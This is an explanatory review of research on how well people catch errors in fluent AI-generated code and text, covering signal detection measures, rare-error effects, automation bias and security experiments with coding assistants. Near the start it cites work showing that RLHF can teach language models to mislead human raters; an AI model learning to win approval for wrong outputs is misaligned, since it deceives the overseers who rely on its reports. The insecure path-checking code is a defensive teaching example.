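# How Accurately People Detect Errors in Fluent AI-Generated Code and Text

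## How error detection is measured

Most text and code from large language models reads well, but some of it is wrong. A program may fail on unusual input, a medical summary may give the wrong dose, or a legal brief may cite a case that does not exist. Research on human error detection measures how often people who check this output catch the mistakes.

People's accuracy in detecting errors matters for both training and using AI models. Developers shape models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human verdicts on a set of outputs, train a second model to imitate those verdicts, and adjust the language model until its outputs score well with the second model (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). Training can therefore reward mistakes that people tend to approve. People also use their own judgment to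 decide which outputs to act on. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said they checked outputs, for example by comparing an answer with other online sources, but a survey of habits cannot show whether the checking works.

### The basic rates

To score a checker, researchers need a gold label, a trusted verdict on whether an output is right. Wen and colleagues counted a program as right if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 tests on average. For their questions about long reading passages, the gold label came from three to five people who worked without a time limit.

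Researchers use the gold labels to calculate four rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags as wrong. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker approves, so it equals one minus the hit rate. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker flags as wrong. The base rate is the share of all outputs under review that are wrong, so it does not depend on the checker.

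The term "false positive" can confuse readers of the original papers. In medicine it means a false alarm, because a positive test reports the disease. Some AI papers treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so their "false positive rate" is the share of wrong outputs that people approve, which is the miss rate. Wen and colleagues use the term this way, as do Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*.

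### Why percent correct misleads

A hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a checker who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Combining the two into a single figure, the percentage of verdicts that were correct, is often misleading. If 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, someone who approves all 1,000 without reading them scores 99%. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) makes the general point that favoring one answer can by itself produce high accuracy when one kind of item dominates the test.

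Psychologists deal with this using signal detection theory, which *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains in detail. In this theory, a checker finds each output suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap because some errors look innocent and some correct passages look odd. The checker flags any output that is more suspicious than a set threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms. To get more hits and fewer false alarms, the checker has to get better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, so that the two groups overlap less.

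The sensitivity index d′ ("d prime") measures how far apart the groups lie, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% is at the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the checker cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones.

A checker with a 70% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate has a d′ of about 1.8, the difference between z(0.70), about 0.52, and z(0.10), about −1.28. *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, a lookup table from MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit, gives 1.81 both for this checker and for one with a 90% hit rate and a 30% false alarm rate. The two are equally good at telling wrong from right, and the second catches more errors because it is quicker to flag something as wrong.

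Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Researchers can test that assumption with graded ratings, but not with yes-or-no verdicts. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also has no finite z. A common correction, used in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), is to replace 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items used to calculate the rate.

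### What happens when errors become rare

In a hypothetical case, the checker with the 70% hit rate and the 10% false alarm rate reads 1,000 outputs. If 100 of them are wrong, the checker catches 70 and misses 30. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 correct outputs, so 44% of its 160 flags are right. If a better model writes the outputs and only 10 are wrong, the checker catches 7 and misses 3, but it wrongly flags 99 of the 990 correct outputs, so under 7% of its flags are right.

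| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Caught | Slip through | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Percent correct | Percent correct if one approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 50 | 87.5% | 80% | 50% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 90 | 44% | 88% | 90% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 99 | 6.6% | 90% | 99% |

The top row resembles many laboratory experiments, where half of the items are wrong, while the bottom row is closer to the daily work of reviewing a good model's output. Fewer bad outputs get through in the bottom row, but reviewers raise about fifteen flags for every real error, so most flags are false alarms.

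The arithmetic also assumes that the checker behaves the same way in every row, and people probably don't. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which participants look for a target such as a letter among other letters, a weapon in a baggage scan or an abnormality in a medical image. When targets were rare, participants became much more willing to answer "absent" (a very large standardised difference of −1.80), while d′ showed no reliable change. In some of the experiments they cite, rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. The pooled figure should be discounted somewhat because smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may be a sign of selective publication. The shift was also stronger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and few people who check AI output at work get feedback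 like that. Visual search also differs from reading prose.

Still, suppose the checker in the example reacts in the same way, and becomes so cautious about flagging errors that they miss 5 of the 10 wrong outputs instead of 3. With d′ unchanged, the false alarm rate falls to about 3.5%, and percent correct rises from 90% to 96%. A manager who looked only at percent correct would conclude that the checking had improved.

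Adding more checkers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students appeared to miss more. This is because if each of three voters independently catches an error with probability p, the majority catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. For example, when p is 0.4, the majority's probability is about 0.35.

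Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling platform, where a fifth of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. The platform mixes in images with known answers and tells users whether they labelled those correctly. When half of these known images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, users missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms. The bias carried over to image classifiers that the researchers trained on the labels. When a fifth of the known images were cancerous and users gave yes-or-no labels, the crowd's labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and the classifiers trained on them missed 24%.

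### Automation bias, fluency and legibility

A second reason to expect weaker checking of better models is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less checking than it needs. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine failed to point it out, and commission errors, where a person follows the machine's bad advice. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14* text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables human overseers to stay aware of this tendency. Awareness may be only a modest safeguard. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable,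 when they are multitasking, and when they are at the end of a shift.

The output's fluency also matters, meaning how well formed, coherent and confident it appears, whether or not it is correct. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who rated language models' answers were more satisfied with deep answers with many references, even when the material's credibility was questionable. It also found that dense information hid contradictions and factual errors from them.

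Legibility is how easily a checker can tell from an output whether it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues measured it by how accurately people with limited time judged solutions to school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to judge. Legibility is different from fluency, since a clumsy proof that shows every step is easier to check than a polished paragraph with no sources.

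### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Studies of whether people can "spot AI mistakes" set their participants quite different tasks.

Reviewers may be asked to locate an error in a specific line of code or sentence, or to judge whether a whole answer is right or wrong. Guessing helps little in locating an error, because it could be in many places. When reviewers judge a whole answer, rejecting a wrong one counts as a hit even if their reason is bad, and tossing a coin would produce a 50% hit rate and a 50% false alarm rate. A 50% hit rate may therefore be respectable for locating a bug but no better than guessing for accepting or rejecting a program.

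Authorship detection means telling whether a machine or a person produced a text, image or voice. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concluded that people on average do not do this reliably better than chance. They did best with voices, less well with images and worst with text. These results do not show how well people detect errors, because machines also write many true sentences. A scientist who mistakes a machine-written abstract for a colleague's has misjudged its origin but may not have believed anything false about the subject.

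The remaining task is avoiding errors in work done with an assistant. Participants write a program or prescribe a drug with a machine's help, without being asked to judge its output, and researchers count the errors in the finished work. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. Such a result measures the assistant's effect on the work, but it is a poor guide to the hit rate, because a participant may have followed a bad suggestion after careful thought or without checking it.

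### How researchers collect the evidence

In the most controlled design, experimenters seed a document with errors, so they know exactly where the errors are. The main weakness is that nobody knows how closely these resemble the errors a model makes naturally. Litvak (2026) acknowledges this weakness in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*. Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers to test AI reviewers, though the same problem would arise with human reviewers. The first set of errors was so easy that leading models scored at ceiling. After Litvak revised the set several times, the best system caught 71. The hit rate therefore depends a good deal on how hard the experimenter makes the errors. Litvak also did not measure false alarms, so the results cannot yield a d′.

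When researchers plant several errors in one document, a glaring one might distract from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) checked for this effect in its data on AI reviewers, which detected 45% of errors when the worst neighbouring error was blatant and 50% when it was clear. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Researchers can instead collect natural errors and use gold labels to identify them. This removes the doubt about realism but makes the scores depend on the labels being correct. If a program passes all its tests but contains a bug the tests do not cover, a reviewer who rightly objects to it is scored as raising a false alarm. Reliable labels are also easiest to get where a test suite or an answer key exists, so the design favours puzzles over the open-ended documents that people check at work.

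In simulated work, participants do a realistic job with invented material, such as an inbox or a patient's file. Its weakness is that participants know no real patient will be harmed if they are careless.

Case records, such as court orders about invented citations, involve real errors with real consequences. They leave out errors that nobody noticed and errors that a colleague removed before they could cause harm, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate, however many cases there are.

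In an audit, researchers check finished documents for errors, for example by checking every reference. They can count the errors that remain, but they don't know how many there were originally. If 30 remain, the original checkers may have caught 70 out of 100 (a hit rate of 70%) or 20 out of 50 (40%).

Another problem with experiments is that participants who know what to look for are more alert than people at work. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants, most of them software engineers, to review human-written code with two seeded security flaws. Among reviewers given no special instructions, 3% found one flaw and 21% found the other. Among those asked to focus on security, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. The instruction did not reveal either flaw, and adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further.

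A role-play experiment with emails suggests that a jump like that may reflect more than greater suspicion. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 participants managed 50 emails, and only half of them knew that the study concerned fraudulent messages. Those who knew took longer and were better at telling fraudulent emails from real ones, but were no more biased towards calling an email fraudulent.

Experiments that tell participants they are testing error detection are likely to report higher hit rates than ordinary checking would produce. The high share of wrong items in many laboratory tasks also raises hit rates. Time limits can lower them. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a question and ten for a program, while a programmer at work may spend an afternoon on the same code.

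## Programmers writing security-sensitive code with an AI assistant

Security flaws are hard to catch because a program that contains one usually does what was asked, such as encrypting a message or opening a file, and goes wrong only when somebody attacks it. In the two best-known experiments on the problem, programmers wrote code with or without an AI assistant, and researchers counted the security flaws in it. One experiment found that programmers with the assistant wrote less secure code, and the other found little difference.

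### Five security tasks with OpenAI's Codex

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 54 people at two large US universities and four companies. Some quit or failed a short code-reading test, which left 47. About two thirds were undergraduates, 19% graduate students and 15% professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and the other 14 to work without one. Those with the assistant typed prompts into a separate window and copied whatever they wanted from the output. Both groups could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew that the problems were about security.

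Two of the researchers read all the solutions and ranked the mistakes by severity. Two raters then graded each solution as secure, partially secure or insecure, or set it aside because it did not run or they could not judge it. An encryption program, for example, was insecure if it used a trivial cipher, such as swapping one letter for another, and partially secure if it hid the message but gave the recipient no way to detect tampering. The raters agreed well (Cohen's kappa between 0.68 and 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague.

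| Task | Language | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message with a secret key | Python | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files only in a safe directory | Python | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
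| Turn a number into text with commas | C | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

The group with the assistant did worse on every task except the one in C. Across all five tasks, 19% of its solutions were fully secure, compared with 31% for the group without the assistant.

In a regression that combined the tasks and allowed for experience, Perry and colleagues found that the assistant group had about half the odds of producing a secure solution. The p-value was 0.056, so if the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one in 18 such experiments. This evidence is weaker than the claim in their abstract that the assistant group's code was "significantly less secure".

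Some of the results depend on a handful of people. In the signing task, one of the 33 people with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with three of the 14 without it. For the database task, Perry and colleagues write that 7% of the control group produced code open to attack, but the figure in their table is 21%. The difference they call significant (p = 0.041) depends on the lower figure, and with the higher one it could easily be due to chance. The clearest gap is in encryption, where about half of the assistant group wrote insecure code, but in the regression even this gap misses the stricter significance threshold the researchers used to account for running several tests.

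### A flaw that a quick test would miss

The file task shows what participants had to notice. It asked for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses access to anything outside a directory called /safedir. One participant first got a function that opened any file, then added to the prompt that it should not open files outside the directory. The assistant produced a function that returned nothing if the path did not start with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. In outline, such a function looks like this:

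```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The function can open files outside the safe directory, although it would seem to work in a quick test. It opens /safedir/notes.txt and refuses /etc/passwd, the file that lists the user accounts on a Linux machine. But it also accepts /safedir/../etc/passwd, because that path starts with /safedir. The two dots mean "go up one level", so the path leads to /etc/passwd.

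A path can also leave /safedir through a symbolic link, which is a file that only points to another location. The link can lead anywhere on the machine even though its own path looks harmless. To block both routes, the function has to canonicalise the path, which means working out where it really leads, and then compare the result with the permitted directory.

Each line of the function does what it appears to do, so a reader can catch the flaw only by knowing that a step is missing. Perry and colleagues found that people who solved the task securely tended to know about canonicalising already or to discover it while searching the web. The researchers suggest that people with an assistant may have searched less. In the assistant group, 73% blocked neither route, compared with 50% in the group without an assistant.

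In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) asked Google's Gemini for a function that sends an image to a web browser. Gemini's code let a visitor download other files by putting two dots in the image's name. Given the same prompt, IBM's watsonx used a library function that only serves files from the chosen directory. Someone who didn't know why that library function exists would have little reason to prefer watsonx's version.

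### What participants believed about their code

Participants also rated the security of their own solutions. On every task, the assistant group gave higher average ratings than the group without it. For encryption, participants who wrote insecure code with the assistant rated its security 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 among those who wrote insecure code without it.

Within the assistant group, people who wrote secure code reported less trust in the assistant. On the file task, their trust averaged 1.5, compared with 4.0 among those whose code was insecure. The gap was similar on the signing task, but only one person in the assistant group solved it securely.

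Participants who wrote secure code also did more to change the assistant's output. Perry and colleagues compared each solution with the assistant's closest output and found that 87% of the secure solutions had needed substantial editing. Participants could also change the assistant's "temperature", which controls how varied its output is. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it submitted insecure code, compared with 70% of those who didn't. Some participants repeatedly used the assistant's last answer as their next prompt until they had something that worked. This was common among prompts whose output participants accepted, but much less common among prompts that led to secure code.

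Distrust and rewording don't necessarily make code safer. Perry and colleagues point out that people comfortable with programming tools may both adjust the settings and write better code. Participants also rated their trust after the work, and someone who has just caught the assistant making a mistake has good reason to trust it less, so low trust could result from noticing flaws rather than cause it.

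### The linked-list experiment

In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. The program stores its items in a linked list, a chain of records that each hold the memory address of the next. C programmers must manage memory themselves, and small mistakes can let an attacker crash the program or take it over. Half of the students had an assistant, based on a smaller Codex model, that suggested the next few lines as they typed.

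Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from. They counted the flaws and called a flaw severe if it was one of the 25 most dangerous types on a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation.

Sandoval and colleagues borrowed a statistical test from medicine, where researchers use it to check that a new drug's side effects are not much worse than the old one's. It shows whether the data can rule out an increase above a chosen margin, here 10%. For functions that compiled, the data ruled out a larger increase in severe flaws per line (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the tests, the data narrowly failed to rule it out (p = 0.06), although the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe flaws per line. They conclude that the assistant brought no new security risk, but their results support a slightly weaker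 claim, that the assisted code was probably no more than 10% worse.

Counting flaws per line also favours people who use more lines for the same job. The assisted group averaged 2.21 severe flaws per function, slightly more than the unassisted group's 2.09. It also finished more functions that compiled (204 against 139), so it handed in more severe flaws in total, 451 against 290.

Students here missed flaws much as Perry's participants did. One second-year student submitted the assistant's suggestion for a function that writes an item's description into a reserved block of memory. The code passed the basic tests but set no limit on the text's length, although the correct limit was defined at the top of the same file. A long item name would therefore overwrite neighbouring memory.

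### Why the results differ

The two experiments agree most closely on C, the language they share. Perry's one C task also showed no large difference in security, but the assistant kept answering it in JavaScript or Go, and no participant copied its output directly. The use of C therefore seems to explain part of the disagreement between the experiments, though Sandoval's students accepted suggestions in C without their code becoming much less secure.

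The kind of task probably matters more. Most of Perry's tasks depended on one or two decisions, such as which encryption library to use, and an assistant that writes the whole function makes those decisions for the programmer. The researchers had already fixed the overall design of the shopping-list program, and most of the risk came from leaving out small checks, which students also forgot when they worked alone. Sandoval and colleagues traced the origin of 564 flaws in the assisted group's code. Students had written 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the assistant's lines were about as flawed as their own.

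Perry's participants also used a more capable version of Codex, which could write whole solutions, while Sandoval's assistant offered short continuations. The more capable model may have done more harm because people relied on it for more of the work, but neither experiment varied the model, so this is a guess. The samples explain less of the difference in results, since both consisted mostly of students, although Perry's control group had only 14 people, so two or three of them could have changed its result.

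The results also differed because the studies scored code differently. Perry and colleagues graded each solution, while Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws. The shopping-list programs averaged about two severe flaws per function, so nearly all of them would have failed on Perry's scale, with or without the assistant.

### Studies with newer assistants

*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023) tested GitHub's Copilot with 25 participants, 19 of whom had never used it. Participants wrote more secure code with Copilot on the harder of two problems, but Copilot made no difference on the easier one.

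Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks each, one with Copilot (then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o) and one without. One task was to write code that opened an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to write code that let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox, with the user's permission. The researchers told the developers that they would judge the code's security as well as whether it worked.

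With Copilot, 91% of developers got the Gmail program working, compared with 45% without it. But none of the solutions the researchers assessed was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, for example, nobody checked that the server's certificate belonged to the server they meant to reach, so an impostor with a valid certificate for some other site could have listened in.

Most developers nevertheless agreed with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". On the connection task, 63% agreed when they had used Copilot and 77% when they had not. On the Gmail task, 77% agreed when they had used Copilot and 64% when they had not. Developers acknowledged that their code was insecure in three of the 44 ratings with Copilot and eight of the 44 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

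These ratings give an approximate hit rate for people checking their own work of about 7% with Copilot and 18% without it. These figures probably understate the developers' accuracy slightly, because the developers may have meant something less demanding by "securely" than the researchers' full list of defences. There is no false alarm rate for comparison because nobody wrote fully secure code.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 159 developers hired through the freelancing site Upwork built part of a small website in Python, including the registration and login pages. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Gemini and a third the paid version. Each working solution earned one point for each of five common flaws it avoided. Scores averaged 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini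 and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Gemini seems to have helped with some flaws but not others. Insecure password storage appeared in 40% of solutions written without AI and about 19% of those written with it. But more than 90% of solutions in every group were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. Only four participants reported doing anything to prevent it.

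The developers avoided about two of the five flaws on average, yet they rated the security of their solutions at an average of 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. One participant said they trusted Gemini's code because they did not know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

The later experiments support only half of Perry's finding about overconfidence. Programmers still overestimate how secure their code is, but they seem to do so about as much without an assistant. Mousavi's experiment could have missed a moderate effect of using an assistant, because only 22 people did each task in each condition. Both experiments tested assistants that answer requests or complete code, so the results may not apply to coding agents, which can write and revise a whole application with little human involvement.

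Programmers rarely ask about security, which is part of the problem. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes sessions with 15 professional engineers. None of them put a security requirement in their first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant danger in an interview. In Mousavi's experiment, only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot.

Asking Copilot for a security review could have removed some of the flaws. Mousavi and colleagues took 38 of the saved conversations and added a request to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". Copilot then fixed 13 of 14 cases in which the code allowed outdated encryption, and 42% of the missing certificate checks. It overlooked several of the flaws in the Gmail task altogether.

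### Missing a flaw or leaving it in

All of these experiments measure the security of the finished code, so when a flaw remains, the researchers infer that the programmer missed it. But a programmer may also notice a flaw and leave it in.

One developer in Mousavi's experiment got the Gmail program working and then asked Copilot to review it for security. Copilot recommended storing the user's credentials in encrypted form, but the developer ended the task without changing anything. This flaw can't be distinguished in the results from one that nobody noticed. As in an audit, researchers can't count the flaws that programmers noticed and removed, so they can't calculate a hit rate, the share of flaws that programmers noticed.

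Sandoval and colleagues came closer to observing the decision itself, because their editor recorded which suggestions students accepted. They followed one flaw in detail, in which the program keeps using memory it may already have freed. The flaw was in the final code of 24 students, and for 17 of them it had first appeared in a suggestion. These students received 230 suggestions containing the flaw and accepted 53. The 77% they turned down doesn't measure how often they spotted the flaw, since students could turn down a suggestion by typing on, perhaps without reading it. The count also leaves out students who kept the flaw out of their final code. To observe misses directly, researchers have to show people code with known bugs and record their verdicts, as some have done with paid reviewers.

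### Flaws in current AI-written code

Code from newer models still needs checking. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote for its benchmark contained exploitable flaws.

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied 200 publicly accessible websites, picked at random from open-source applications that people had built almost entirely with Claude Code or Lovable. AI agents searched the code for flaws, and two of the researchers checked each candidate against the code and the live site. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, about two thirds of them of high or critical severity, and found at least one in 91% of the applications. These projects may have had very little human review, so the figures are a poor guide to the code that a professional team would release.

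Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, report that chatbots still produce scripts with the two weaknesses from Perry's file task: paths that lead out of a directory and unsafe symbolic links. Their evidence is limited to nine scripts and an AI reviewer, which they told to list at most five problems per script and which listed exactly five every time.

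Some of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found needed no special knowledge to spot. In one live application, the login code looked up a user by email address and let them in without checking a password. A comment just above the line that logged the user in was a reminder to add the password check later.

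## Reviewers searching code for known bugs

The simplest way to test whether reviewers notice bugs is to plant some, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI did in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They mainly wanted to test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they had trained to critique code, but they also measured how well people critiqued code without help.

### Paid reviewers at OpenAI

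The reviewers were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Each reviewer received a request and the code ChatGPT had written in reply, in which another contractor had hidden a bug. The reviewer then wrote a critique of whatever seemed wrong. Reviewers could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them. The median review took about 50 minutes.

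Other contractors then scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the hidden bug. They had a description of the bug but did not know whether a person or a model had written the critique, and nobody scored their own critique.

The contractors who reviewed the code missed most of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues give the catch rate only as a bar in a chart. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services to businesses, estimates from the chart that the contractors caught about 25% of the bugs and CriticGPT over 75%. The contractors had to name the bug, so 25% is a better result for them than it would be for the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who only had to call a whole program right or wrong within ten minutes.

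### How the contractors hid the bugs

Contractors made the bugs by editing ChatGPT's answers by hand. For each bug, they wrote the explanation they would have given if they had caught it in a review, and that explanation became the gold label.

McAleese and colleagues also gave the people inserting bugs an AI critic and asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both AI critics and the research team. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly at this, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces.

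This screening gave the contractors harder bugs than a random selection would have, but it doesn't explain why CriticGPT beat the contractors. It removed bugs that were easy for an AI critic, so if anything it put the models at a disadvantage.

McAleese and colleagues also collected bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own. In each case, an earlier contractor had rated the answer low and described a clear problem. Human reviewers did better on these natural errors than on the planted bugs, but the natural errors were less severe on average, and the set excludes any that the earlier contractors missed. The share of ChatGPT's own errors that reviewers would catch probably lies between their results on the planted bugs and their results on the natural ones.

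### Why the reviewers missed them

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the low catch rate. The most important is that the contractors wrote short reviews. They also sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

Short reviews may reflect caution as much as poor ability to find bugs. Throughout the project, critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the planted bug. The models' critiques were also much more likely than the contractors' to contain trivial complaints and imaginary bugs. In signal detection terms, the contractors seem to have used a stricter criterion for reporting a bug, and this accounts for some of the gap between them and CriticGPT. Calculating how much would require a false alarm rate, which the main test can't provide because every program in it contained a planted bug.

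The specialist knowledge that reviewers lacked included familiarity with particular Python libraries. McAleese and colleagues give an example of how narrow such knowledge can be. They gave GPT-4 the file task from Perry's experiment, in which a function must refuse to open anything outside /safedir. GPT-4's solution converted the path to its absolute form, which removes any double dots, and then checked that the result started with "/safedir". This closes the hole that Perry's participant left open, but it still allows a file such as /safedir-private/notes.txt, because that path starts with the same letters, and it doesn't deal with symbolic links. CriticGPT pointed out both problems. The researchers say it also overstated the severity of several complaints, including that the function opened files only for reading.

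Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did. In a separate experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and comments from an early critic model made no significant difference.

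McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI could have found better reviewers than these contractors, but their results matter because they were typical of the people whose ratings shaped ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which accompanied the paper, warns that a more accurate model makes subtler mistakes that are harder for trainers to spot. It also notes that the answers in the study were quite short and that each error could be pointed out in one place. Reviewers of the long programs that coding agents now write may have to connect several distant lines to see that anything is wrong.

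### Errors that nobody planted

McAleese and colleagues also looked for mistakes in ChatGPT's training data, most of it unrelated to code. They ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked a contractor to review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

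The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had already reported a problem, so it does not mean that a quarter of all the "flawless" answers were bad. Some contractors may also have believed a critique that was wrong, since there was no independent gold label. The 6% may be too low. If the second contractors were no better at finding errors than the first, they would have missed many of the same ones.

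Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, measured more directly how often programmers overlook a model's natural errors. They had ChatGPT answer questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. Participants in the user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time, for a hit rate of 61%.

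The 61% hit rate is more than twice the rate for OpenAI's contractors. The most likely reason is that nobody had screened these errors for subtlety, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Participants still missed errors 39% of the time, and half of the answers contained one. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time because the answers were comprehensive and well articulated, in other words fluent.

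ChatGPT has improved greatly since 2023, so the 52% is out of date. The 39% describes people rather than the model, so it may be less outdated, but it could be too low for current models if their remaining errors are harder to notice.

### Searching familiar and unfamiliar code

OpenAI's contractors were reading code that was new to them. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how much it helps a programmer to have just built the code with a chatbot, writing the prompts, reading the replies and fitting the pieces together.

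The researchers recruited students, university staff and professional developers, and analysed the results of 35 people. Each participant solved one small Java task alone and another with a chat model, and only read the description of a third. One task was to turn a percentage into a grade. The researchers tested every solution and had participants fix any that failed. They did not mention that a search for errors would follow, because participants might then have studied their code unusually closely.

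The experimenter then planted four small changes in each participant's two solutions, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. A change might replace a plus with a minus, reverse a condition or shift a number by one. Participants marked the changes they found, without running the code or looking anything up.

| Code being searched | Planted changes found | Average seconds per change found | Share of markings that were wrong |
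|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant alone | 88.5% | 37 | 2.4% |
| Produced by the participant with a model | 80.0% | 60 | 3.4% |
| Unfamiliar | 66.9% | 109 | 12.7% |

People searching unfamiliar code found fewer of the changes, took longer and marked more correct lines as wrong. A shift in how readily they marked lines can't alone produce this pattern, so familiarity must have made participants better at telling wrong lines from right ones.

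Oertel and colleagues attribute the advantage to what a programmer knows from writing the code. An author knows what each line was meant to do and can compare the code with that intention. A stranger has to work out what the code does and then check it against the task description. Someone who used a model has read and assembled the code but hasn't made all of the decisions in it, so falls somewhere in between.

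There is strong evidence of a gap between unfamiliar code and code produced with a model (p < 0.001 for the time per change), but the gap between model-produced and self-written code is less certain (p = 0.043). This second gap is also smaller than the table suggests, because a few very slow searches raise the averages. After adjusting for the task and the participants' experience, the researchers estimate 33 seconds per change for self-written code, 42 for model-produced code and 87 for unfamiliar code.

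Much of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the changes they found in their own work, and for 34% of those they found in model-produced code. The experiment is therefore a poor simulation of checking a model's first draft. The experimenter had altered code that used to work, so anyone who remembered the working version could spot the change without following the logic. A model's own errors are there from the beginning, so reviewers have no working version to remember. An author who misunderstood the task would even remember the mistake as correct. Familiarity probably helps less with such errors than with planted ones.

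Using the model still saved time overall. Participants finished the programming task in about 14 and a half minutes with it and 25 minutes without it, and their later search for planted errors took only half a minute longer if they had used it. However, they missed 20% of the planted errors after using the model, compared with 11.5% after working without it.

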